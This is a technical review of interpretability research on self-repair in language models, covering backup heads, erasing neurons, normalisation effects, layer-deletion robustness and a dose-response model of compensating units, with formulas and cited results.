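Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation is largely the release of existing suppression. If so, why would a model learn to suppress its own predictions? Gupta and colleagues propose that smaller models overshoot and rely on later suppression to correct the excess. They measured the correct name's lead after each layer of undamaged Pythia models. In the four smaller models, the lead rose above its final value partway through, then fell. In the two largest, it peaked at the output. Suppression heads reduced the lead by about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model, a quarter of the final lead, but by only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the larger model had much less suppression to release after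 damage.

Saved copies from the training of four of these models broadly support the idea, since suppression grew or declined along with the overshoot. But Gupta and colleagues didn't intervene in training to test whether one causes the other, and the size of the overshoot depends on the method used to read the intermediate layers.

Larger models still have backups too. When Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 responding heads in the 12-billion-parameter model from adjusting, the damage grew by about 0.30 logits, even though the net response of all the model's attention heads had been only 0.07 logits. Some heads' gains may be cancelling out others' losses, a possibility Gupta and colleagues leave to future work.

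Rushing and Nanda offer a broader account, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token from early on, and many components reduce the error in whatever guess reaches them. Several heads at different depths may be able to make the same correction. A signal in the stream triggers the first of these heads, whose output includes a signal to later heads that the correction has been made. If an experimenter deletes the first head, the original signal stays in the stream and triggers a later head instead, so no component needs to have developed as a spare.

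Rushing and Nanda tested part of this by taking a head's output and adding it to the head's own input in a second run. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to how much of their output was added. The effect was clear in one GPT-2 Medium head when they added three times its normal output. These self-repressing heads behave as the hypothesis predicts, as if their output signalled that the task was complete. Other heads were self-reinforcing and contributed more, which is harder to reconcile with a process that reduces error. Some showed a mixture of the two.

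On more general text, the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes move names without any ablation. In the usual task, they also begin to move names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both results suggest that the two groups can move names in response to the same signal, and that the name movers usually do so first.

Induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, don't seem to be repaired, which counts against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda, who report this, call the evidence anecdotal. A more basic difficulty is that some tasks need a chain of different steps, which a later layer can't easily redo. In the name circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads have to act after the repeated name has been detected and before the name movers act. Rushing and Nanda think some jobs may be too fundamental or too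 resource-intensive for several heads to share.

Since then, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, have found widespread correction in undamaged models. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which pairs of layers write to the residual stream. It is 1 when the directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. MLP layers did most of the correcting.

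The pattern is learned during training. In OLMo 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had appeared by 21% and then strengthened. It also depends directly on the earlier layer's output. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled that output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction instead, most strongly in the early part of the network. They warn that removing a layer's output is such a large change that it puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that the next layer's response to the removal may have a separate cause.

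Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. For the last part of "1,808,202", a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They did not test this directly. If they are right, erasure is an ordinary part of computation, much as it is in iterative inference. However, the correction is strongest in the first two thirds of the network, whereas the erasing MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues found are late. It is also absent from GPT-2, where self-repair is best documented, and from Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suspect that dropout in those designs is the reason, which would mean that dropout suppresses one form of correction rather than producing it.

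### Skipping and swapping layers

If many layers only refine an existing guess, a model should still work well after losing one layer or running two in the wrong order. Researchers had already seen this in residual networks for image recognition, which also add each layer's output to a running sum. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test of deleting single layers, this time in a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely worsened its predictions.

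Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Outside the sensitive layers at either end, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. Swapping did less harm than deleting, which suggests that the order of some operations hardly matters. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the residual stream, which lets each layer's output bypass the layers after it. Training can therefore form many short routes that each contribute to the answer, so losing one seldom changes the result. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, perhaps because of dropout, but its layers are also smaller, so deleting one removes less.

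A model can stay accurate after losing a layer because later layers compensate, or because the layer contributed little that mattered on the test. Accuracy after the deletion can't distinguish these cases, so these results don't show self-repair. Telling the cases apart requires comparing the effect of the deletion with the layer's direct effect.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested how skipping a single layer of Llama 3.1 70B affects the remaining layers on school-level maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Skipping a second-half layer still affected the prediction of the current token, but had almost no effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction,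 in steps that are largely independent of one another. That fits iterative inference well for the second half of the network but poorly for the first, where layers build on each other's results.

This result seems to conflict with McGrath and colleagues, who found strong responses to ablations at layers 18 and 23 of 32, but the measurements differ. Csordás and colleagues recorded how much a later layer's whole output vector changed, and a small change in a long vector can still change one logit a lot. They also used ten maths problems rather than a large set of factual prompts.

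*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) shows that whether two layers count as interchangeable depends on the test. One test replaces a layer's weights with a copy of another layer's, and a second swaps the two layers. On Qwen3-8B, the tests identified different layers as safe to delete, and deleting those chosen by the swap test did several times less damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of test made no difference to the damage. Similarity between internal representations was a poor guide on Qwen3-8B. Deleting the layer chosen that way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by the swap test.

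Removing more layers also does more damage, especially when the layers are adjacent. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. With eight layers skipped, the model kept 94% of its score on maths word problems when the selection method avoided consecutive layers, and 40% when the method allowed them. On a coding test, the figures were 60% and 8%.

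Much of the apparent redundancy of layers comes from testing models on easy tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing early or middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowers its accuracy on maths questions, and that a narrower range of layers matters for commonsense questions. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting a single layer from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters could sharply reduce their maths and coding scores while leaving summarisation almost intact. Without certain middle layers, Llama also got many more sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 wrong when tested on only the first token of the answer, so the losses were not only due to small errors accumulating over a long answer.

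Retraining did not fully restore performance. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and trained the remaining model on answers from the intact one. The smaller model recovered about 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that require writing out an answer. Even after they retrained all the remaining weights on the same kind of maths problem as the test, it scored at most 51.5%, up from 0.9%, while the full model scored 79.3%.

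## How normalisation and a few neurons offset the loss of one attention head

The Hydra experiments removed whole layers while a model completed factual statements. Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs when a model loses a single attention head while processing ordinary text. They took a million tokens from The Pile, the mixed collection of documents used to train the Pythia models, and resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn. For every token, they compared the head's direct effect with the change in the logit of the token that actually came next. They repeated this with GPT-2, other Pythia models and, on less text, Llama-7B.

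Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text would be mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on these tokens. The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the logit by a small but noticeable amount.

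Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. In Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads on 5,000 separate tokens. Two of the heads looked repaired on average, but on some tokens the model made up for almost none of the loss, and on others it made up for more than the head had contributed. The other two heads showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. One of these two had a large direct effect on some tokens, which suggests that the model may repair its loss almost completely.

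McGrath and colleagues had seen similar noise when they ablated layers. Rushing and Nanda had hoped a smaller disturbance would give cleaner results, but it didn't. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single mechanism or to follow a simple rule, such as 70% repair for all late heads.

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, which was especially puzzling because no head or MLP comes after them. In this model, the heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input and run in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow the last layer's heads.

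### Repair without a component that responds

The explanation lies in the normalisation step, which researchers often treat as a technicality. Let $r$ be the final residual stream at one position, $S$ the measure of its size by which the model divides it, and $w$ the part of the unembedding that belongs to the correct token. The logit is then $r \cdot w / S$. (LayerNorm also subtracts an average and applies some learned weights, but researchers can fold these steps into the neighbouring matrices.)

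Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by some vector $\Delta H$, and its size from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{r \cdot w + \Delta H \cdot w}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \Delta H \cdot w / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with the original divisor. Subtracting the original logit gives the formula in Rushing and Nanda:

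$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the stream shrinks, $S/S'$ is above 1 and the first term raises a positive logit. The second term makes the head's own loss slightly larger, but a head's direct effect is usually much smaller than the whole logit, so the first term wins. Taking $\Delta\text{DE}$ away from both sides leaves the self-repair:

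$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right).$$

The repair is thus a percentage of the logit that remains after the head is removed. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, removing the head takes away 0.5 of direct effect, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The formula for self-repair gives 2% of 14.5, or 0.29, which is more than half of the loss, even though the outputs of the remaining heads and neurons have not changed.

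The percentage repaired depends heavily on the size of the original logit. With the same head and ratio, a logit of 5 gives a repair of 0.09, or 18% of the loss. A logit of 30 gives 0.59, or 118%, so the model appears to predict the token better without the head. This may explain some of the variation between tokens.

Normalisation multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it can't change their order or restore an answer the model has lost. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15.0 and a rival has 14.8, and the head contributes nothing to the rival. Ablating the head lowers the correct token to 14.5 and leaves the rival at 14.8. Rescaling then raises them to 14.79 and 15.10. By the usual measure, the model has repaired 58% of the damage to the correct token, but it now gives the wrong answer, by a slightly larger margin than it would without rescaling.

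Normalisation also has less influence on experiments that measure the difference between two tokens' logits, because the factor then multiplies only that difference. Rushing and Nanda calculate that a factor of 1.02 adds 0.2 logits when two tokens are 10 logits apart. That is sizeable compared with a head's direct effect, which is seldom far above 1 logit. The same factor would add only about 0.05 to the 2.57-logit margin between two names in GPT-2 small.

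### Why removing a head shrinks the stream

All this requires $S$ to be larger than $S'$. Rushing and Nanda suggest that $S$ is usually larger because when a head strongly promotes the right token, other components probably promote it too. The head's output then points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter.

The geometry also shows why the type of ablation matters. If $H$ is the head's output and $R$ is everything else in the stream, the squared length of the intact stream is

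$$|R + H|^2 = |R|^2 + |H|^2 + 2\,R \cdot H.$$

Zero ablation leaves only $|R|^2$, so the stream shrinks even if the head's output is unrelated to the rest, and grows only if that output pointed strongly against the rest. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output from another text, which may be about as long as the original. That restores the $|H|^2$ term, but there is no particular reason to expect the new output to line up with $R$, so the last term is still missing. Mean ablation should fall in between, because averaging many outputs cancels much of their length.

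Rushing and Nanda compared the normalisation divisor, which reflects the size of the residual stream, before and after ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. They used the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The stream shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Zero ablation can even reverse the apparent role of a head. In another last-layer head of the same model, zeroing the output raised the correct logit on some tokens that the head had been supporting. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%, which makes $S/S'$ about 1.05. By the formula, the logit of 15 in the example, with a direct effect of 0.5, would then rise by about 0.26. But the types of ablation do not always differ this much, and for one head in GPT-2 small, all three changed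 the divisor by similar amounts.

### How much of the repair is normalisation?

When the ablated head is in an earlier layer, later heads and MLP layers can also respond. Rushing and Nanda added up the changes in the direct effects of all these components and attributed the remaining self-repair to normalisation. On average across many layers, this remainder was around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect.

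That figure is much less exact than it looks. Dividing by a direct effect close to zero gives enormous percentages, so Rushing and Nanda limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, which biases the average. If normalisation restored 150% of the direct effect on one token and removed a further 150% on another, the true average would be zero, but the capped average would be 50%. They note that their result may partly reflect normalisation outweighing the direct effect in 30% of cases, and they treat it as evidence that the mechanism exists rather than as a measurement of its size.

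It is also unclear what the 30% is a share of. The experiment measures normalisation's contribution as a share of the head's direct effect, but the paper's discussion describes it as up to around 30% of the self-repair. These shares can be very different. In the last-layer example above, normalisation's contribution equals 58% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained far less. They studied models judging whether a statement is true or false, and disturbed one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. Some later neurons that had opposed the correct verdict then opposed it less or began to support it, a change the researchers call recruitment. They checked whether a change in the final normalisation divisor could have produced recruitment, using 50 pairs of statements in each of three models and one responding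 neuron per model. In six of the twelve comparisons, normalisation would have changed the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction. In the other six, it explained at most 4.5% of the recruitment.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows why the share is so small. On true statements, its contribution to the verdict went from −1.42 to +1.22 under the strongest disturbance. The change in the divisor alone would have moved it to about −1.31, and no rescaling could have made it positive, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change the sign.

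This is consistent with the earlier result. Rushing and Nanda measured the factor's effect on an entire logit, to which every component in the model contributes, while Ahmad and colleagues measured its effect on one neuron's contribution. A 2% increase adds 0.29 to a logit of 14.5 but only 0.03 to a contribution of 1.42.

The interventions also differ. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the matching statement of the opposite kind, rather than deleting it, and in the stronger versions went several times further in that direction. A replacement can be as large as the original or larger, so the stream need not shrink. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew as the disturbance got stronger, and normalisation then reduced every contribution instead of amplifying it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation is a source of self-repair when researchers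 delete components, and recommend controlling for it in those experiments.

Gong and colleagues found that normalisation can make backup heads harder to identify. They removed the name movers from GPT-2 small and looked for heads whose importance had grown, then repeated the search with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value from the intact run. The known backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so most of it came from something other than rescaling. Among the remaining heads, average growth fell from about zero to clearly negative. Normalisation had been making many unrelated heads look more important than they were, so the backups stood out better once the divisors were fixed.

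The other 19% refers to the growth in the backups' own effects. Repair is the part of the name movers' contribution that the whole model made up for, so the 19% doesn't estimate how much of the repair on this task comes from normalisation. I would be wary of any single figure for normalisation's share, since that share depends on the quantity measured, the size of the logit and the kind of ablation.

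### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If normalisation complicates these measurements, researchers can study a model without it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the divisors in GPT-2 small with constants. Replacing them all at once broke the model beyond recovery, even though the stream's size varies little between most tokens. Replacing them one at a time, with brief training after each step, worked. The finished model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 0.05 higher than that of a normally fine-tuned copy. He roughly estimated that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

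*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On text filtered to exclude unfamiliar tokens, the models without LayerNorm had a loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher than the best version with LayerNorm. On unfiltered text, the largest model failed badly on very few passages, apparently because it assigned extremely high probabilities to wrong predictions.

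With a constant divisor, $S/S'$ is always 1 and the formula gives no repair, so any self-repair in these models would have to come from heads and neurons. Baroni and colleagues used the models to test attribution methods. In one test, they calculated the effect of each head in GPT-2 small in two ways. They first used direct logit attribution, which keeps the divisor from the normal run, and then subtracted the head's output from the final stream and let the divisor adjust. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the effect in the original model and by 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

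The two calculations differ only in whether the divisor responds, so the 49% is in effect another measurement, for zero ablation, of the mechanism Rushing and Nanda describe. It includes cases where normalisation made the loss worse as well as cases where it offset part of the loss, so it does not mean that normalisation restored 49% of the effect. Still, the divisor's response can be about half as large as the effect a researcher is trying to measure.

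Heimersheim had concluded from the first model's good performance that treating LayerNorm as linear probably hides little important behaviour. Both results can be true because a model can learn to predict text almost as well without an adjustable divisor, but in a model that has one, a small change in the divisor can distort the measured effect of a single head.

Attribution patching uses gradients to quickly estimate the results of activation patching. Removing LayerNorm did not make these estimates more accurate, so their errors must come mainly from other parts of the network.

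Removing LayerNorm also disabled GPT-2's "confidence neurons", a few neurons in the last MLP layer that write large vectors but affect all the logits about equally. These neurons can lengthen the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest of these neurons made predictions worse. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating them had no effect, and the model was overconfident. The intact model therefore makes some use of the divisor, and experiments that hold the divisor fixed leave out this effect.

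### Neurons that stop erasing

Normalisation explains only part of the repair. McGrath and colleagues had already traced much of the rest to MLP layers that erase less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the individual neurons responsible.

One experiment ablated a head just before the final MLP layer in Pythia-160M and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most for the loss. For each token, it then identified the neuron whose direct effect had increased most. On many of these tokens, the neuron had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation, an effect called anti-erasure.

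The MLP layer as a whole nearly always supported the correct token in the intact model. Anyone who measured only the layer's total would have seen that support increase and might have taken the layer for a backup. The erasure was visible only in individual neurons. Selecting the neuron that rises furthest probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because that neuron will tend to be one that started low.

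A few neurons can account for much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the neurons in the final MLP layer by how much they repaired. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the tokens tested. Often, the top few neurons together repaired about as much as the whole layer.

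Roughly 60% of the other neurons barely changed, while the remaining 40% shifted up or down by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired most accounted for only about half of all the movement in the layer. The top few neurons can match the layer's total because that total is what remains after the opposing shifts cancel. Llama-7B also differed from the other models, since only its top-ranked neuron typically pushed against the correct token before the head was removed. Its other leading neurons must have repaired mostly by some means other than releasing erasure.

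The neurons involved also change with the text. For the same head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda took the tokens with the most self-repair and listed the ten neurons that contributed most to the repair on each. No neuron appeared on more than 16% of these lists, although the same neurons often recurred within a single prompt. Different neurons probably erase different kinds of prediction. Other researchers had found "suppression neurons" in GPT-2 that lower the probability of a group of related tokens, and such a neuron would respond only when the text made one of its tokens likely. This makes anti-erasure hard to predict for a head in general, because the neurons that respond depend on what the head is helping to predict.

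### What an ablation can still tell

Because of these mechanisms, ablation can give very different scores to two heads that contribute equally, which is a serious criticism of the method. The score depends on what a component contributes, but also on the size of the logit, the change in the normalisation divisor and which neurons were opposing the component.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair does limited harm to circuit finding because importance is heavy-tailed, meaning a few heads matter far more than the rest. Suppose that, without repair, removing one head would lower the logit by 2, while removing a typical head would lower it by 0.02. If the model makes up for 70% of the first loss, the remaining drop of 0.6 is still thirty times the typical effect, so the head clearly belongs in the circuit.

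The argument is weaker for components near the cut-off. If a head is worth 0.10 logits and the model repairs 80% of its loss, the head scores 0.02. Another head worth 0.05 logits, with no repair, scores 0.05. A cut-off of 0.03 would keep the less important head and drop the more important one. The argument also assumes that much of the loss remains after repair, which is not true on every task. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, the margin fell by only about 11%. Nor does the argument help a researcher who needs the actual size of an effect.

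Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects, but many heads affect the output indirectly, by passing information to other heads. It is also unknown whether normalisation and anti-erasure matter as much for these indirect effects.

They recommend keeping the network closer to its normal states, first by avoiding zero ablation. Results from Gong and colleagues support this. When they deleted the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time to look for backups, the AUC was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resample ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. Their own method, conditional co-ablation, was also least accurate with zero ablation, but the differences were much smaller.

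A second remedy is to freeze normalisation by recording the divisors in a normal run and reusing them after the ablation. The divisors must come from the same prompt, since using a single average value for all prompts broke Heimersheim's model before retraining. Gong and colleagues checked that replaying the recorded values in an undamaged model reproduced its logits to within 0.001. Freezing removes only the repair that comes from rescaling, so backup heads and anti-erasure neurons can still respond.

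The third is path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the name circuit. If the experimenter lets a head's altered output reach only the final logits and freezes the divisor, nothing can compensate, and the result is the change in the head's direct effect. This avoids self-repair by measuring only what the head contributes along one route, so it can't predict how the model would behave without the head.

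## Is compensation a reaction to damage or a fixed opposition?

McGrath and colleagues found both backup and erasure in one model, and described the backup as a form of "adaptive computation". Ahmad and colleagues argue that something like erasure explains self-repair in general. On their account, some later components oppose a signal in fixed proportion to its strength, whether or not the model is damaged, so a deletion that removes the signal also removes the opposition.

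Deleting a component can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it only compares the model with and without that component. A component that responds gradually and one that switches on abruptly can produce the same two measurements. Ahmad and colleagues therefore chose a task in which they could weaken a signal in steps and even reverse it.

### True, false and a few core neurons

They gave four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) short factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". For each model, they kept only the pairs where it answered correctly for both statements, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average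 logit of the right answer word across its spellings minus the average logit of the wrong one.

Much of the verdict depended on a core of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement, the margin fell by between 52.7% and 56.6%. In Gemma, the combined margin on the true and false statements fell from 9.50 to 4.38. This swap supplies the signal for the opposite verdict, so removing the signal without reversing it would probably reduce the margin only about half as much.

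The researchers used only the weights to find units that might compensate. They worked out which tokens each unit promotes and suppresses most, and kept units with a word such as "true", "fake" or "wrong", in any language, among those tokens. Most of these were MLP neurons, and the rest were narrower parts of attention heads or MLP layers. The researchers fixed the list before the experiments, and it contained 81 units that come after a core neuron and can therefore respond to it.

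### Measuring the dose

Suppose a core neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron has its normal activation. At 0 its activation is midway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which statement the model was given. At −1 it has the activation it would have on the partner statement, so its signal is fully inverted. Below −1 the inverted signal is stronger than the partner statement would produce.

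Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which goes beyond full inversion, and +1.5 on the false one, which strengthens the correct signal. In both cases the neuron indicates "false" more strongly than it normally does on the false statement, even though zero ablation looks like removal.

Replacing the activation with an average of 3 gives a dose of 0 on this pair. On another pair, with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same replacement gives a dose of −5 on the true statement, because the dose is measured relative to a much smaller contrast. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. When resample ablation draws from a balanced set of statements, about half the replacements come from statements with the same verdict and give a dose near +1, while the others give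 a dose near −1.

This may explain the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. If each replacement delivers a different dose, a unit with a perfectly regular response will still seem to compensate strongly on one prompt and hardly at all on the next. But Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on ordinary text, so it is unknown how much of the noise comes from uneven doses.

### A straight line that looks like recruitment

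With the core held at a given dose, the researchers replaced a later unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, where they held the core at the mirror-image dose. The resulting drop in the verdict margin is the unit's contribution, $E$. It is positive for a unit that supports the verdict and negative for one that opposes it. Layers after the unit were free to respond, so $E$ is a total effect. Between normal and inverted signal, they found that it roughly follows

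$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The first term is the unit's contribution from information that reaches it by other routes. The slope $\gamma$ is its coupling to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the verdict more strongly as the core's signal grows, and a unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

Consider an invented unit with own = +1 and $\gamma = -3$. In the intact model it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the verdict. When an experimenter removes the core's signal, the second term disappears and the unit contributes +1, which supports the verdict. Nothing has switched on, because the unit had the same +1 and the same slope all along, and in the intact model the −3 outweighed the +1. At half the normal signal, the formula gives −0.5, which is partway between −2 and +1.

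### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line at doses of +1, 0 and −1. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had no measurable slope and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off. The researchers then tested the same lines, without refitting them, at doses of +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, with a typical error of about 9% of a unit's range.

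Each unit needed separate "own" values for true and false statements. With a single value, predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average. Even with two values, the line predicted new measurements of one of Mistral's strongest counterweights no better than the average did.

The new doses also lie between the fitted ones, so they are a better test of whether the response is smooth than of whether it is linear. A curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and show that allowing a curve hardly changes the estimated slopes. The responses level off beyond full inversion, where only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines.

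The weights provide a separate check. For each unit, the researchers compared the direction the core writes in with the directions the unit reads. Closer alignment went with stronger coupling, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This would be surprising if the slopes were merely a by-product of the intervention. But alignment predicts only how the units rank by strength, and it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It is also about as closely related to a unit's contribution in the undamaged model as to its slope, so it doesn't show that the weights encode the slope in particular.

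Post-training doesn't seem to create the effect, since the same units responded in the base versions of all four models. Many of these units also responded to an unrelated disturbance that the researchers had trained to alter the verdict.

### Counting units is not counting repair

The count of 68 coupled units shows how common this kind of response is on the list, but not how much of the lost verdict it restores. In Gemma, with the core fully inverted, overriding a single neuron's response cut the remaining margin on true statements from 1.55 to 1.08. In Llama, all 18 coupled units were counterweights, yet overriding the strongest one only moved the margin from 1.44 to 1.42. Ahmad and colleagues don't use the usual measure of self-repair, which compares the combined response of all later components with the core's direct effect.

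The selection of units also matters, because components without readable labels are far more numerous and could behave differently. The researchers say that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to their list. All the results come from one task, at the one position where the model gives its verdict, so they don't show what happens when a model writes a longer answer.

About two thirds of the counterweights have a negative "own" term, including the strongest one in each model. Unlike the invented unit, these would still oppose the verdict, though less strongly, if the core's signal were removed. Qwen's strongest counterweight contributed −5.7 across the two statements in the intact model and still about −1.0 with the core fully inverted. It supported the verdict only at more extreme doses. In an ordinary deletion, then, most counterweights should look like the anti-erasure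 neurons that Rushing and Nanda found. Most switches from opposing to supporting the verdict depend on giving the model the wrong signal instead of none.

These units also respond more to other signals than to the core's. Among the units with a clear contribution in the intact model, the core's signal accounted for a median of 39% of that contribution.

### The name-completion heads again

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, whose components other researchers had already chosen. They used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and made pairs by swapping the two names in a sentence. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that sit in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

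Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest, as one would expect from a head that suppresses whatever the name movers predict. Five of the other six heads were backup heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The sixth was head 10.0, the third name mover, which seems to act partly as a backup for the other two.

The three exceptions were two backup heads with no measurable response and head 11.10, the second suppressor, whose response curved. Ahmad and colleagues traced the curve to head 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the core's signal. When they controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response of 11.10 became almost straight, and its $R^2$ rose from 0.41 to 0.97.

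So the law fits best on a head that earlier work had already identified as a suppressor, and the evidence that it applies to the backups is weaker. Their five slopes predict a combined rise of about 0.3 logits when the core's signal goes to zero, while the eight documented backups gained 1.11 logits in Gong and colleagues' experiment. The two figures needn't match, because they come from different measures and different sets of heads.

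But the interventions also differ in what they change. A neuron has one activation, so any replacement value falls somewhere on the dose scale, whereas a head outputs a vector. Exchanging the names changes the part of the vector that encodes which name is correct and leaves whatever the two runs have in common, perhaps including a signal that some name has been copied. Deleting the head removes both parts. McDougall and colleagues found that an unidentified signal drives most backup heads. If that signal is in the shared part, the dose scale would miss it. This is an inference, but it would explain why the measured slopes are so small.

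### Two channels in one account

Gupta and colleagues provide independent evidence because they account for the whole loss, including the effects of parts of the network that nobody selected in advance. They deleted the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the right name, and the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Known suppression heads supplied 0.32 logits by suppressing less, all other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, and the change in normalisation supplied the rest.

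The share of compensation that comes from suppression heads varies even between models trained on the same data. After deletions that removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, the suppression heads in Pythia-410M restored 0.58 logits and the other surviving attention heads added 0.17. In Pythia-1B, the suppression heads restored nothing, while the other attention heads added 1.11. Reduced suppression by the known suppression heads therefore can't explain all of the compensation. But the rest isn't necessarily a reaction to damage, because Gupta and colleagues put every other component into one category, and some of those components may be counterweights too.

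A further experiment on the Pythia models left the retrieval heads working but removed their output from the input to selected later heads. The suppression heads responded. The backup heads barely did, although they had responded when the retrieval heads were deleted. So whatever drives the backup heads must reach them mostly through other components.

This is evidence against the simple view that each backup reads the failed head directly and opposes it. It is a bigger problem for the role that Ahmad and colleagues give to direct wiring than for the law itself, because a fixed coupling can run through intermediate components, as it does for head 11.10.

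### Can a backup be dormant and coupled?

A unit can be both a dormant backup and an always-active coupling, because the first term describes its contribution and the second describes its slope. Suppose a unit has own = +3 and $\gamma = -3$. In the intact model the terms cancel and the unit contributes nothing, so deleting it has no effect. Removing the core's signal leaves a contribution of +3. The unit is therefore a dormant backup by Gong and colleagues' test and a counterweight by Ahmad and colleagues' definition.

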